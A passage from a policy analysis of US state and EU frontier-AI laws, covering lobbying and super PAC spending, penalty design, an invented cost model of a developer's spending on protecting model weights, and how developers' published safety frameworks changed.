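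In Tennessee the groups again registered lobbyists before the bill appeared, and they ran a public campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, opposed the bill in writing (Bos (2026), in *Tennessee SB 2171/HB 1898*). On 7 April the bill's Republican sponsor, Senator Ken Yager, told a committee that a call that morning had led to an amendment suggested by the White House. He said the bill now regulated "only chatbots" and no longer regulated a company simply for being a frontier developer.

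The state House passed the narrowed version by 94 votes to none on 16 April, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898*. That version no longer included duties specifically for frontier developers. BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* marks the Senate's companion bill as dead on 24 April, but State of Tennessee's *Tracked and Passed Legislation* lists the House bill. Both could be right, because a legislature often drops one chamber's bill when it adopts the other's.

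The three campaigns produced no new security duty for frontier developers. In Illinois, where Democrats hold power and the White House had less influence, the same approach produced a law that requires an audit. Party control seems to have mattered more than the lobbying budget, though four states are too few to prove it.

Spending the $50,000 could still have been reasonable. If lobbying had cost that much in each of the four states, the one success would have cost $200,000 in lobbying fees, plus staff, polls and texting. This is only an illustration, since the cost of the Illinois campaign is unknown, but the sum is small enough for a single donor to pay and for a funder to accept several failures.

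### What companies and their executives spent

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund — Lobbying Spend* puts the Action Fund's federal lobbying that year at about $420,000, though the site could not confirm the figure when it checked. If the figure is right, the industry outspent the Action Fund by about 300 to one.

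The ratio overstates the spending gap on security. AI lobbying also covers issues such as chip exports and copyright, and much of the $130 million would have been spent even if nobody had proposed a rule about model weights.

State figures are just as easy to misread. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all lobbied against SB 1047, and OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in the spring of 2024, according to KQED. Google's California spending jumped in the third quarter, while the bill was on its way to Newsom. But LAist found that $9.75 million of it went to two associations that advertised against bills about paying for journalism, so that money should not be counted as opposition to SB 1047.

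By 2026 much of the money had moved into elections. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in the company. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them. Meta also said it was ready to put tens of millions of dollars into each of its own state-level super PACs (Future Caucus).

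A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported in June that $20 million of the $80 million had come from Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports regulation.

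The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act. That is about nine times what the Action Fund spent on all its work in 2024. Bores lost in June, but said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

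The industry's network became more cautious after that. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and held $34 million in cash. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. It also reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 races. The donors included researchers at AI companies. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million.

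These totals do not divide neatly into industry and its critics. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political gifts from AI companies, executives and investors, but it includes Anthropic's, some of which supported regulation. In May 2026 OpenAI backed the Illinois audit bill while a network that its president, Brockman, had helped to fund was fighting the legislator who wrote New York's law. Brockman's gifts were not the company's, but they could have confused legislators about what OpenAI wanted.

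### Why no sum belongs to the security clause

None of these figures shows how much was spent on security requirements alone. The Action Fund spent at most $2.4 million on SB 1047 in 2024, but that sum also covers its federal work, and security was only one of the bill's duties. Economic Security California Action lobbied for the same bill largely to support CalCompute. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported SB 1047, guessed that somebody had made a deal to combine the group's wishes with those of the safety campaigners.

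Spending on SB 53 is also hard to attribute to security, because the security of weights is one of ten topics in the law's required frameworks, and the frameworks are only part of the law. A funder could assign a tenth or a twentieth of a campaign's cost to security, but either fraction would be arbitrary.

It makes more sense to estimate how much the security clause added to a campaign's costs. Suppose a campaign spends $1 million on a bill with ten provisions. Dropping the security clause might not save any money, because the lobbyists would still hold the same meetings. If the clause made the bill no harder to pass, it added almost nothing to the cost. It would have done the campaign serious harm if it had provoked opposition that sank the bill, but opponents of SB 1047 mostly attacked other provisions.

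Funding a broad bill may therefore be a cheap way for a donor to obtain a weak security clause. The cost of a demanding clause is harder to estimate, because a requirement to reach SL4 could become the main dispute in a bill, and campaigners would then have to spend money defending it specifically.

### The charge of undue influence

Critics object that the money comes from few people and that those people have close ties to the companies. Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy paid for AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. One fellow worked at OpenAI right before joining the office of a senator who was planning AI licences. Tim Stretton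 of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

The closest personal ties were with Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in the company in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and recommended some of its grants to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later went to work at the company. In September 2023 Matheny, who had overseen technology policy in the Biden White House before he ran RAND, joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic. He left the trust that December, several months before RAND published its security levels.

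Those named in the investigation denied any improper motive. Moskovitz promised to put all returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. Open Philanthropy said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company, and RAND said its rules prevent donors from influencing its findings. Horizon said it did not screen fellows for their beliefs about AI risk or direct them to particular offices. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but had also promised ideological diversity.

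Whatever the motives of those involved, a privately circulated proposal can shape a bill before the bill's opponents know the proposal exists. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, circulated a detailed licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047, made a similar complaint about California in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He argued that Wiener had relied on a small, like-minded community and that the Center for AI Safety had drafted the bill "in all but name". Ball put Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center at nearly $10 million, but the published grants total about $12.5 million.

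Ball also pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had co-founded a start-up that might have sold compliance services if the bill had passed. After the press reported this, Hendrycks announced that he would divest. This was a conflict of interest, since SB 1047 would have required developers to pay for outside audits. The drafting was less unusual, because interest groups of all kinds sponsor and help write bills in California. Wiener may have consulted too narrowly at first, but critics later won many amendments.

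Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that AI licensing would protect the leading companies, since few others could meet the conditions. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that rules for frontier models burden only companies with vast resources. The state laws passed since then mostly support the spokesperson's view, because they don't require a security plan from companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Raji's argument would be stronger against a requirement to reach SL4 or SL5, because much of the cost of an isolated data centre is the same for any developer, and the richest companies could most easily afford it.

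In the Republican states, critics accused the campaigns of partisanship. The Washington Examiner stressed Encode's liberal donors and the Democratic backgrounds of some of its staff. Encode replied that it worked with both parties, and the Secure AI Project said that strong public support for AI rules probably explained why so many politicians approached it. Tallinn's grants also do not fit the accusation very well, since in 2025 they included $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank.

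The Secure AI Project has the weakest answer to questions about its funding. Its leader came from the largest funder in the field, it has worked on bills in at least five states, and it names none of its donors. The law does not require it to name them, but it could easily do so, and it asks AI companies to publish their plans so that the public can, as Doris told Nebraska's senators, "hold them to their own promises" (Nebraska Legislature).

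## What the laws share, and what breaking them would cost

The table below compares California's vetoed SB 1047, the three state laws that passed, and the EU Code.

| | Who sets the standard? | Attackers named | Who checks? | Must a company report a theft of weights that hurt nobody? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The law: "reasonable" protections | Advanced persistent threats and other sophisticated actors | An auditor the developer hires each year | Yes, if it demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, mostly after harm |
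| SB 53 (California) | The developer | None | Nobody routinely | No | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | The developer | None | Nobody routinely, though a state office can ask for more information | No | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The developer | None | An auditor the developer hires each year, from 2028 | No | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
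| EU Code and Article 55 | The law: "adequate" protection, which the Code spells out | Insiders, and professional groups with up to €1 million | The AI Office | Yes, within five days | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

All three states let the developer decide how much security is enough, and none specifies what kind of attacker the developer must be able to stop. Their legislators knew that publishing plans would not be enough. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes a finding that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, and the New York State Senate copied the sentence into its own act. But in both states the sentence is only a statement of intent, and the attorney general cannot fine a company for failing to take due care.

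The state penalties also don't vary with a company's size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that needs a security plan, and 0.002% for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The EU's maximum fine rises with the company's size, and SB 1047's would have risen with the cost of the company's models.

### What CSIS and AEI concluded

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine frameworks: six state bills, the EU Code, promises that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. All nine require or promise a written safety framework, its publication in some form, an assessment of risks, and measures to reduce them. All but Anthropic's proposal include security measures such as protecting model weights. CSIS found that omission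 surprising because the weights are so valuable to a developer.

The near-unanimity on security overstates how much the frameworks agree, because CSIS recorded only whether each one mentions security, not how much it requires. SB 1047's duty to have reasonable protections and SB 53's duty to describe whatever protections exist both count as mentions.

CSIS found much less agreement on which models to cover. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above the states' threshold of 10^26 operations and about fifteen more above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers rarely publish their computing figures, so Epoch has to estimate them.

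Over time, the state bills moved from substantive duties towards disclosure. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which legislators in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved their bills in the same direction once California had settled on a version that industry could accept. SB 53 probably made it easier for advocates to pass similar laws, but it also made a weak security clause the norm. The effect is not absolute, since Illinois still added an audit.

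CSIS also concluded that mandatory shutdown powers had lost support, but its analysis ends five months before Newsom proposed such a power for California. The same proposal would cap "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems develop their own successors, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

CSIS argues that the frameworks resemble one another because the same companies, academics and advocacy groups helped shape them, in some cases with the same philanthropic funders. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. The Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, shows how small this circle is. Of its writers and advisers, two have since moved to Coefficient Giving, one to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California office that receives incident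 reports. A donor who funds a good idea in this circle may see it adopted in several places, but a bad compromise can spread the same way.

George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center describes the three state laws as an apparently coordinated set that brings American regulation close to the EU's AI Act. The comparison is fair for published frameworks but misleading for security, where the state laws require much less.

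*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a generally pro-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS is also fairly positive about the state laws but doubts that legal duties alone will prevent a catastrophe, since skilled attackers can often get past current safeguards. It cites a rating by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the best company scored only 34% for the maturity of its risk management.

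Both think tanks judge the design of the laws, but a law's effect on security also depends on what a company would gain by ignoring it.

### How much security a company would choose to buy

Economists often analyse security budgets with a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published in 2002. A company that spends nothing on security has some chance of a breach, and a breach would cost it a certain sum. Each extra dollar of spending lowers the chance, but by less than the dollar before it. The company should stop spending when another dollar would reduce its expected loss (the chance of a breach multiplied by its cost) by less than a dollar.

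Gordon and Loeb found that, for two broad families of curves relating security spending to risk, the best amount for a company to spend is never more than about 37% of the loss it would expect with no security. Other researchers have since constructed curves for which the best amount is higher. Either way, a company that spends the best amount will usually leave some risk of theft.

In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, added to their model the harm that a breach does to other people, which a company has little reason to count. The White House Council of Economic Advisers warned of "rational underinvestment" from the same problem in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018). A company can underinvest in this sense without being careless or mistaken about the risk.

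An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a company called Cedar has a turnover of $50 billion a year and one valuable set of model weights. If it spends *z* million dollars on security in a year, the chance that someone steals the weights is:

0.5 / (1 + 0.1*z*)

A theft would cost Cedar $2 billion and do a further $30 billion of harm to others.

With no security, the chance of theft is 50% and Cedar's expected loss is $1 billion. If Cedar spends *z* million dollars on security, its expected loss plus that spending is 1,000 / (1 + 0.1*z*) + *z* million dollars. An extra million dollars of security reduces the expected loss by about 100 / (1 + 0.1*z*)² million dollars. This saving equals the extra spending when 1 + 0.1*z* is 10, so Cedar's total cost is lowest when it spends $90 million.

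The level of spending that is best for everyone depends on the full loss of $32 billion, not just Cedar's $2 billion. Spending an extra million then saves 1,600 / (1 + 0.1*z*)² million. The saving equals the extra spending when 1 + 0.1*z* is 40, which happens at $390 million.

| Cedar's security budget | Chance of theft | Cedar's expected loss | Cedar's total cost | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
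| $0 | 50% | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $16,000 million |
| $90 million | 5% | $100 million | $190 million | $1,690 million |
| $390 million | 1.25% | $25 million | $415 million | $790 million |

Raising Cedar's security budget from $90 million to $390 million would cost it $300 million and reduce its expected loss by $75 million, a net cost of $225 million. Cedar's shareholders would therefore prefer the smaller budget, even though the larger one would spare other people $1,125 million of expected harm, five times the net cost to Cedar.

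### When a fine would change Cedar's mind

Suppose a law required the level of protection that $390 million buys. A single $1 million fine could not make Cedar comply, because even if Cedar were certain to be caught, it would save $224 million by paying the fine and keeping its old budget.

A fine of 3% of Cedar's turnover would be $1.5 billion. Cedar would then comply if ignoring the law carried more than a 15% chance of the fine, because 15% of $1.5 billion is $225 million. This assumes that the regulator never fines a company that complies. If it mistakenly fined 5% of compliant companies, the chance of a fine for ignoring the law would have to exceed 20%.

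The $1 million fine would be far too small even if a theft did only $3 billion of harm to others. In that case, the best budget for everyone would be about $148 million, and moving to it would cost Cedar about $21 million net. A 1.5% chance of the European fine would be enough to outweigh that cost.

The size of the company matters more. A developer with the same model and the same risks as Cedar but a turnover of less than $7.5 billion would face a maximum European fine of less than $225 million. It would do better to pay the fine, even if it was certain to be caught. Start-ups can train very dangerous models long before their turnover reaches $7.5 billion, so a fine capped at a percentage of turnover can be a weak deterrent for the companies with the least money for security.

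It is hard to say whether a real developer faces a 15% chance of a fine, because the AI Office has no record of fines yet and has to learn about a problem before it can act. Herbosch notes that OpenAI has not said whether it told the Office about a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. Employees can help regulators learn of problems. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident more broadly for its whistleblower rules than for its reporting rules, and the broader definition includes a theft of weights that causes only a loss of property. The act therefore protects an engineer whose job is to prevent such thefts, although the company may not have to report them.

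A fine that a regulator can impose only after a theft is much less effective. At Cedar's preferred budget, the chance of a theft is 5%, so even if the fine always followed a theft and complying companies were exempt, it would have to exceed $4.5 billion to make Cedar comply. If companies were fined for every theft, however careful they had been, a $1 million fine would raise Cedar's best security budget by about $25,000. A $100 million fine, which is 10% of the cost of a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, would raise it by about $2.5 million. This small effect is a serious weakness in SB 1047's percentage penalties.

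SB 1047 had a stronger remedy. According to the National Law Review, California's attorney general could also have sought monetary and punitive damages. If Cedar had to pay for all the harm a theft caused, its own loss would be $32 billion, and it would choose to spend $390 million even if no regulator set a standard. But Cedar might not have $32 billion, and the state would have to prove that an attack somewhere in the world used Cedar's stolen model.

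*Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024), a Bank of Canada paper, reaches a similar result with a different model, in which companies spend too little on security because clients cannot observe how much they spend. The paper finds that a regulator can correct this either by requiring a minimum investment or by making companies bear the losses their clients would otherwise suffer. The three state laws do neither for model weights.

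Cedar's smooth curve is the least realistic part of the example, because security often comes in large steps. A company cannot buy half of an isolated data centre. If Cedar had no useful option between its $90 million programme and a $390 million one, a fine slightly too small to justify the whole step would not lead it to spend more. In the model, Cedar also knows its chance of theft, which RAND's experts could not agree on for any real company.

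### How many violations?

State fines apply to each violation, so a company could owe more than $1 million. To reach $225 million, California's attorney general would need to prove 225 violations at the maximum rate. New York or Illinois would need to prove 76, because the fine for each violation after the first can reach $3 million. If Cedar thought it had only a 10% chance of being caught, those numbers would rise to about 2,250 and 751.

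None of the three laws specifies how to count violations. Suppose Cedar commits in its plan to having two people approve every request for access to the weights, and one manager approves 300 requests alone. A prosecutor could count 300 violations, while Cedar would call it a single failure to follow the plan. Like the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, the other two laws tie the penalty to the severity of the violation, so a court would be unlikely to impose the maximum 300 times for a lapse that hurt nobody. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would avoid part of this argument by setting a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

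Under New York's original maximum penalties, which still appear in the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), Cedar would have reached $225 million after nine violations.

But even a very large number of violations would not push Cedar towards $390 million, because it could publish a plan describing its $90 million programme, follow it exactly and owe nothing.

### Lost customers and withdrawn models

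Cedar might care more about its reputation than about a fine. If it earns 45 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, losing 1% of its sales for a year would cost it $225 million. An Illinois audit that found serious failures could plausibly cause a loss that large, since the developer has to publish a summary. This is the best argument for AEI's view that transparency is a good place to start.

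In the example, Cedar's $2 billion loss already includes the customers it would lose after a theft. Only customers who would leave over weak security before any theft give it an additional reason to spend, and there may not be many of them. The clients in the Bank of Canada's model want good security because a breach would hurt them. But most of the harm from stolen weights would fall on people who aren't Cedar's customers. The risk that a foreign state might misuse a copy of Cedar's chatbot gives a customer who uses it to write invoices little reason to switch. A government or a bank that trusts Cedar with secrets would demand better security.

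Losing the right to sell a model would be a stronger threat. If Cedar earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, it would take in about $27 million a day there, so an order to withdraw its models would cost it $225 million in sales in a little over eight days. A 90-day withdrawal would cost it about $2.5 billion. If all of that were lost profit, a chance of just over 9% that the withdrawal would be ordered would be enough to make Cedar comply. Unlike a fine, this threat also works against a start-up that has little revenue but depends on its next release to raise money.

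The AI Office can order a withdrawal only in an extreme case, and it would be reluctant to cut off millions of users over a weak password policy. A company may reasonably put the chance of a withdrawal well below 9%. The Trump administration can already hold up releases, but its criteria are unpublished, as ARI complained, so a company can't know whether better security would get its model released. Newsom's proposed shutdown power could be a clearer threat, provided the legislature ties it to a security standard.

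CSIS points to a related gap. Anthropic chose to limit the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, but no authority could have forced it to, and another company might have chosen differently. If New York had kept the RAISE Act's ban on unreasonably risky releases, the state could have blocked such a release, which would cost a developer much more than a $1 million penalty.

### Suits by shareholders

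Published security plans create another legal risk. If a company publicly claims protections for its weights that it does not have, investors who bought its shares may say they were deceived.

The state laws don't give investors this claim. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, and Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) expressly creates no private right to sue. Both texts exclude a fall in share value from "damage to or loss of property", so a crash in a developer's share price cannot by itself count towards the $1 billion of damage that makes an event catastrophic. The exclusion does not block shareholder lawsuits under other laws, because both texts preserve the rights and remedies those laws provide.

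Federal securities law is the most important of these. An investor who sues generally has to prove that the company made a false statement about something important, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that the investor relied on the statement and lost money when the truth came out. The law covers private sales of shares as well as trades on a stock exchange. Before SB 53, a developer could reduce the risk of such a suit by saying very little about its security. Now it has to publish a framework, and a lawyer can compare each sentence with what its staff were doing.

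The American software company SolarWinds is a precedent from outside AI. Russian spies broke into the company and used its updates to reach many of its customers. Shareholders alleged that SolarWinds had misled them about its security, including in a statement on its website, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $26 million to settle the case. That is 26 times California's maximum fine for one violation, but small compared with the $225 million that better security would cost Cedar.

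A suit against a larger company could cost more. Suppose Cedar is worth $500 billion and its shares fall by 4% when the public learns of a theft and a false security plan. Shareholders would lose $20 billion. If they recovered 5% of that, Cedar would pay $1 billion. But at a budget of $90 million the chance of a theft is 5%, so the expected cost of the suit is $50 million, and insurance might cover some of it. Even with the expected cost of state fines added, that would be too little to justify the larger budget.

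Cedar could also avoid such a suit more cheaply by describing its modest security accurately, because investors cannot sue a company for deceiving them with a true statement. Courts tend to treat phrases such as "appropriate safeguards" as too vague for an investor to rely on, so a vaguely worded plan would carry little risk of a suit even if the safeguards were poor.

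## Whether developers spend more on security because of the laws

No frontier developer appears to publish what it spends on protecting model weights, and none of the laws requires it to. The evidence is therefore indirect, but it suggests that the state laws have led to little additional spending so far. The EU Code has probably led to somewhat more, because it calls for specific measures that some developers may not have had.

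### What developers disclose about money

Investors would look for a company's security budget in its share prospectus, but American accounting rules let the company include security costs in broad categories such as research or administration without showing them separately. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, is dated 26 October. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main findings from the document. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power, but none of the findings concerns security spending.

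Cedar, the invented company in the previous section, had to spend an extra $300 million a year to reach the level of security that was best for everyone. That is about 0.2% of the money Anthropic had on hand, so the price of guards, software and tamper-resistant chips is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a developer this rich. Strict security also slows research, as the former White House official Brianna Rosen pointed out, and budgets don't record those delays. A developer could therefore lose a lot of research time to security while its security budget barely changed.

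Developers say little about the size of their security teams either. They mostly publish lists of measures and certificates, and sometimes name the attackers they want to stop.

### How four frameworks changed

A published framework is weak evidence about spending, because a company can improve its security without describing it, or describe an old measure for the first time. But if a law made developers buy new protection, some of it would probably appear in these documents. The EU's security duty began to apply in August 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The table compares what four developers published before and after those dates.

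| Developer | Earlier text | Later text | Law cited in the later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025: independent checks of its threat models, sample-based audits of security controls, tests by expert hackers | July 2026: controls "regularly tested and independently reviewed" | SB 53, for which Anthropic wrote the document |
| OpenAI | April 2025: layered defences, restricted access and independent audits, among other controls | May 2026: a list of measures under the heading "Protection of unreleased model weights" | SB 53 and the EU Code |
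| xAI | February 2025 draft: security good enough to stop a motivated attacker who does not work for a state | June 2026: a written Security Goal that also covers insiders and state-sponsored attackers | The EU Code |
| Microsoft | February 2025: a discussion of how to improve the framework every six months | February 2026: the same discussion every twelve months | "Regulatory obligations", unnamed |

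The law's influence is easiest to see at xAI. In December 2025, xAI (2025) stated that its framework complied with SB 53. Six months later, xAI (2026) promised to maintain a "documented Security Goal" and review it at least once a year. The term comes from the EU Code, which the document cites in its footnotes. Preparing seriously for state-sponsored attackers would be expensive, but the new wording only commits xAI to recording whom its measures are "designed to protect against". The 2025 draft had less capable attackers in mind, but it aimed for security that would actually prevent a theft.

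OpenAI says its *Frontier Governance Framework* is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", and a heading in it repeats a phrase from SB 53, "unreleased model weights". The framework lists encryption, continuous monitoring, multifactor login and approval by more than one person, most of which a careful company would already have had. OpenAI (2026) also said that its older Preparedness Framework, which includes practices beyond what the law requires, remained the foundation of its approach. The company seems to have written a new description of its security for regulators without announcing a new security programme.

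Until February 2026, Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy contained the detailed audit promises in the table. Anthropic also promised in the policy to pause training if a model needed stronger security than the company had in place, and to delete a model's weights if the company could find no adequate way to protect them. Version 3.0 dropped the promise to delete weights and kept only a promise to delay if Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic said it wanted commitments that were realistic for one company acting alone.

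Anthropic moved its audit promises, in a much vaguer form, to the Frontier Compliance Framework it publishes under SB 53. California could not have fined Anthropic for skipping an audit promised only in a voluntary policy, unless the company had also misled people about it. The state can now enforce the promise, but the promise is so vague that Anthropic would find it hard to break. From 2028, an Illinois auditor would also check this vaguer version.

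Microsoft's change is small, but it is the only one of the four for which the company gave the law as its reason for doing less. Microsoft had promised to review its framework twice a year, but moved to once a year, the minimum under both SB 53 and the EU Code, "to align with regulatory obligations". The review covers the whole framework, so the change does not show that Microsoft cut its security spending. But a legal minimum can replace a stricter voluntary practice, and a donor would have to subtract that loss from any gains elsewhere.

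### Most revisions weaken commitments

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a larger comparison, supports the same conclusion. Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. A language model did the first round of coding, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The share was 78% for revisions made before SB 53 took effect and 72% for later ones.

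The fall of six percentage points is too small to credit to the law, since each figure is based on only a handful of revisions. The high share before 2026 is also a reason not to blame SB 53 for the weakening, because developers were already loosening their frameworks when nobody could fine them for breaking one. Zhu's figures are still consistent with developers responding to SB 53's incentive to promise less.

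The study is less informative about security. Zhu found 34 material changes to security commitments but did not report how many were weaker and how many stronger. Developers had published some account of the revision for 29 of them, but in a little over half of those cases a reader could not have learned from the account what had changed and in which direction. Counting commitments also treats them as equal, so a developer that dropped three minor promises and added hardware limits on outgoing data would look worse even though its data would be much harder to steal.

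The changelog of Anthropic's compliance framework covers four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Its entries mention risk thresholds and terminology but no change to the security section. Anthropic has removed the three earlier versions from the site, so readers cannot check whether it made unlisted changes to that section in the law's first seven months.

xAI published no explanation at all for any of its revisions, as far as Zhu could find. The June 2026 revision contained 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened, removed or moved a commitment. SB 53 requires a justification for material changes, so California's attorney general could reasonably ask xAI for one. Zhu would go further and make developers list every material change and its direction. That would not reveal what anyone spent, but it would stop a weaker security promise from slipping past unnoticed.

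### How much was already normal practice

A law can only make developers spend more if it requires something they were not already doing. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), Stelling, Yang and colleagues searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including their frameworks and model reports, for passages that matched each measure in the sixteen safety and security commitments of the EU Code's third draft. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

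Much of the Code therefore probably restates what leading developers already claimed to do. The drafters probably intended that, since signing is voluntary and the Code has to be acceptable to companies. But five companies out of more than a dozen is a minority. A measure that was routine at Anthropic could have been new to a company with a smaller security team, in which case most of the additional spending would be at companies that had lagged behind. The study also relied on what companies wrote, which may overstate what they did. Stelling and colleagues stress that it does not assess legal compliance. It covers the March 2025 draft, and the final Code changed the security commitments.

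Anthropic was probably ahead of most other developers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter protections for its weights that it adopted in May 2025, before either law applied. Its own policy did not require them for the model it was selling at the time, but the company acted in anticipation of more capable ones. The new protections included limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, a measure that appeared in the final EU Code two months later. Anthropic may have expected the Code, since drafts had been circulating for months, but the law is unlikely to have been the main reason because the company had promised such protections in its policy since 2023.

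When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. It was the first major developer to publish its plan for complying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), and it described much of that plan as an evolution of what it had done for years. Anthropic wanted the bill to pass, so it had a reason to make compliance sound easy, but its claim fits the text of SB 53, which a developer can satisfy by describing whatever it does now.

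Developers can also write the description at little expense. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has put its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) in the public domain, so any company may copy it. The sample is written for a hypothetical developer, and a key shows which passages derive from the EU Code and which from SB 53. The November version draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53. METR warns that the sample may not fully comply with either and that it does not reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

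### Trade secrets and customers

Frontier developers have strong reasons to improve their security apart from these laws. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted which employees could discuss or see sensitive projects, kept some technology on computers without an internet connection, introduced fingerprint checks and hired more security staff. The changes had sped up after January, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that OpenAI suspected had been trained on answers from OpenAI's models. OpenAI made these changes before the EU's security duty applied and before California passed SB 53. The changes also covered research know-how, which the state laws and the final EU Code largely leave out.

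xAI describes another measure that protects the company's own business. It tries to stop rivals from distilling its models' reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it answers. None of the state laws' clauses on weights asks for this. A developer that pays for it voluntarily would probably pay for much of its other security too.

Customers are another reason developers spend on security. OpenAI and xAI cite SOC 2 Type II reports, in which an outside accountant examines whether a company's controls worked over several months. Businesses commonly ask software suppliers for such a report before sharing data with them. xAI also bases its security on NIST 800-171, a list of requirements that the US government wrote for contractors holding sensitive but unclassified federal information. A company selling chatbots only to the public would have little reason to choose that standard,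 which suggests that xAI had government contracts in mind. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Customers' security concerns overlap only partly with what the laws protect. A SOC 2 report can reassure a bank that its documents are safe even if the audit didn't cover whether a spy could copy the model's weights. Encryption, access records and staff screening help protect both the documents and the weights, but hardware limits on outgoing data do little for the bank. If a developer paid for such limits soon after a law began to require them, the law would be a more plausible cause than customer demand.

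Governments have also pressed developers without passing a law, as when the White House obtained promises from them in 2023 and when export controls were imposed on Anthropic in June 2026. Better security is one of the few things a company can offer officials who are worried about its models. Such pressure might have increased security spending more than SB 53 did, though there is no figure for that either.

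### Incidents and what they led to

A breach often leads a company to spend money quickly, whether or not the law requires it. In May 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had published a private access key online. For about two months, anyone who found the key could have used unreleased xAI models, including some apparently customised for SpaceX and Tesla. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an intruder at Mixpanel, a supplier that analysed traffic on OpenAI's developer website, had taken customers' names and email addresses. OpenAI dropped the supplier and said it would raise its security requirements for all the others, though no AI law required it to do either.

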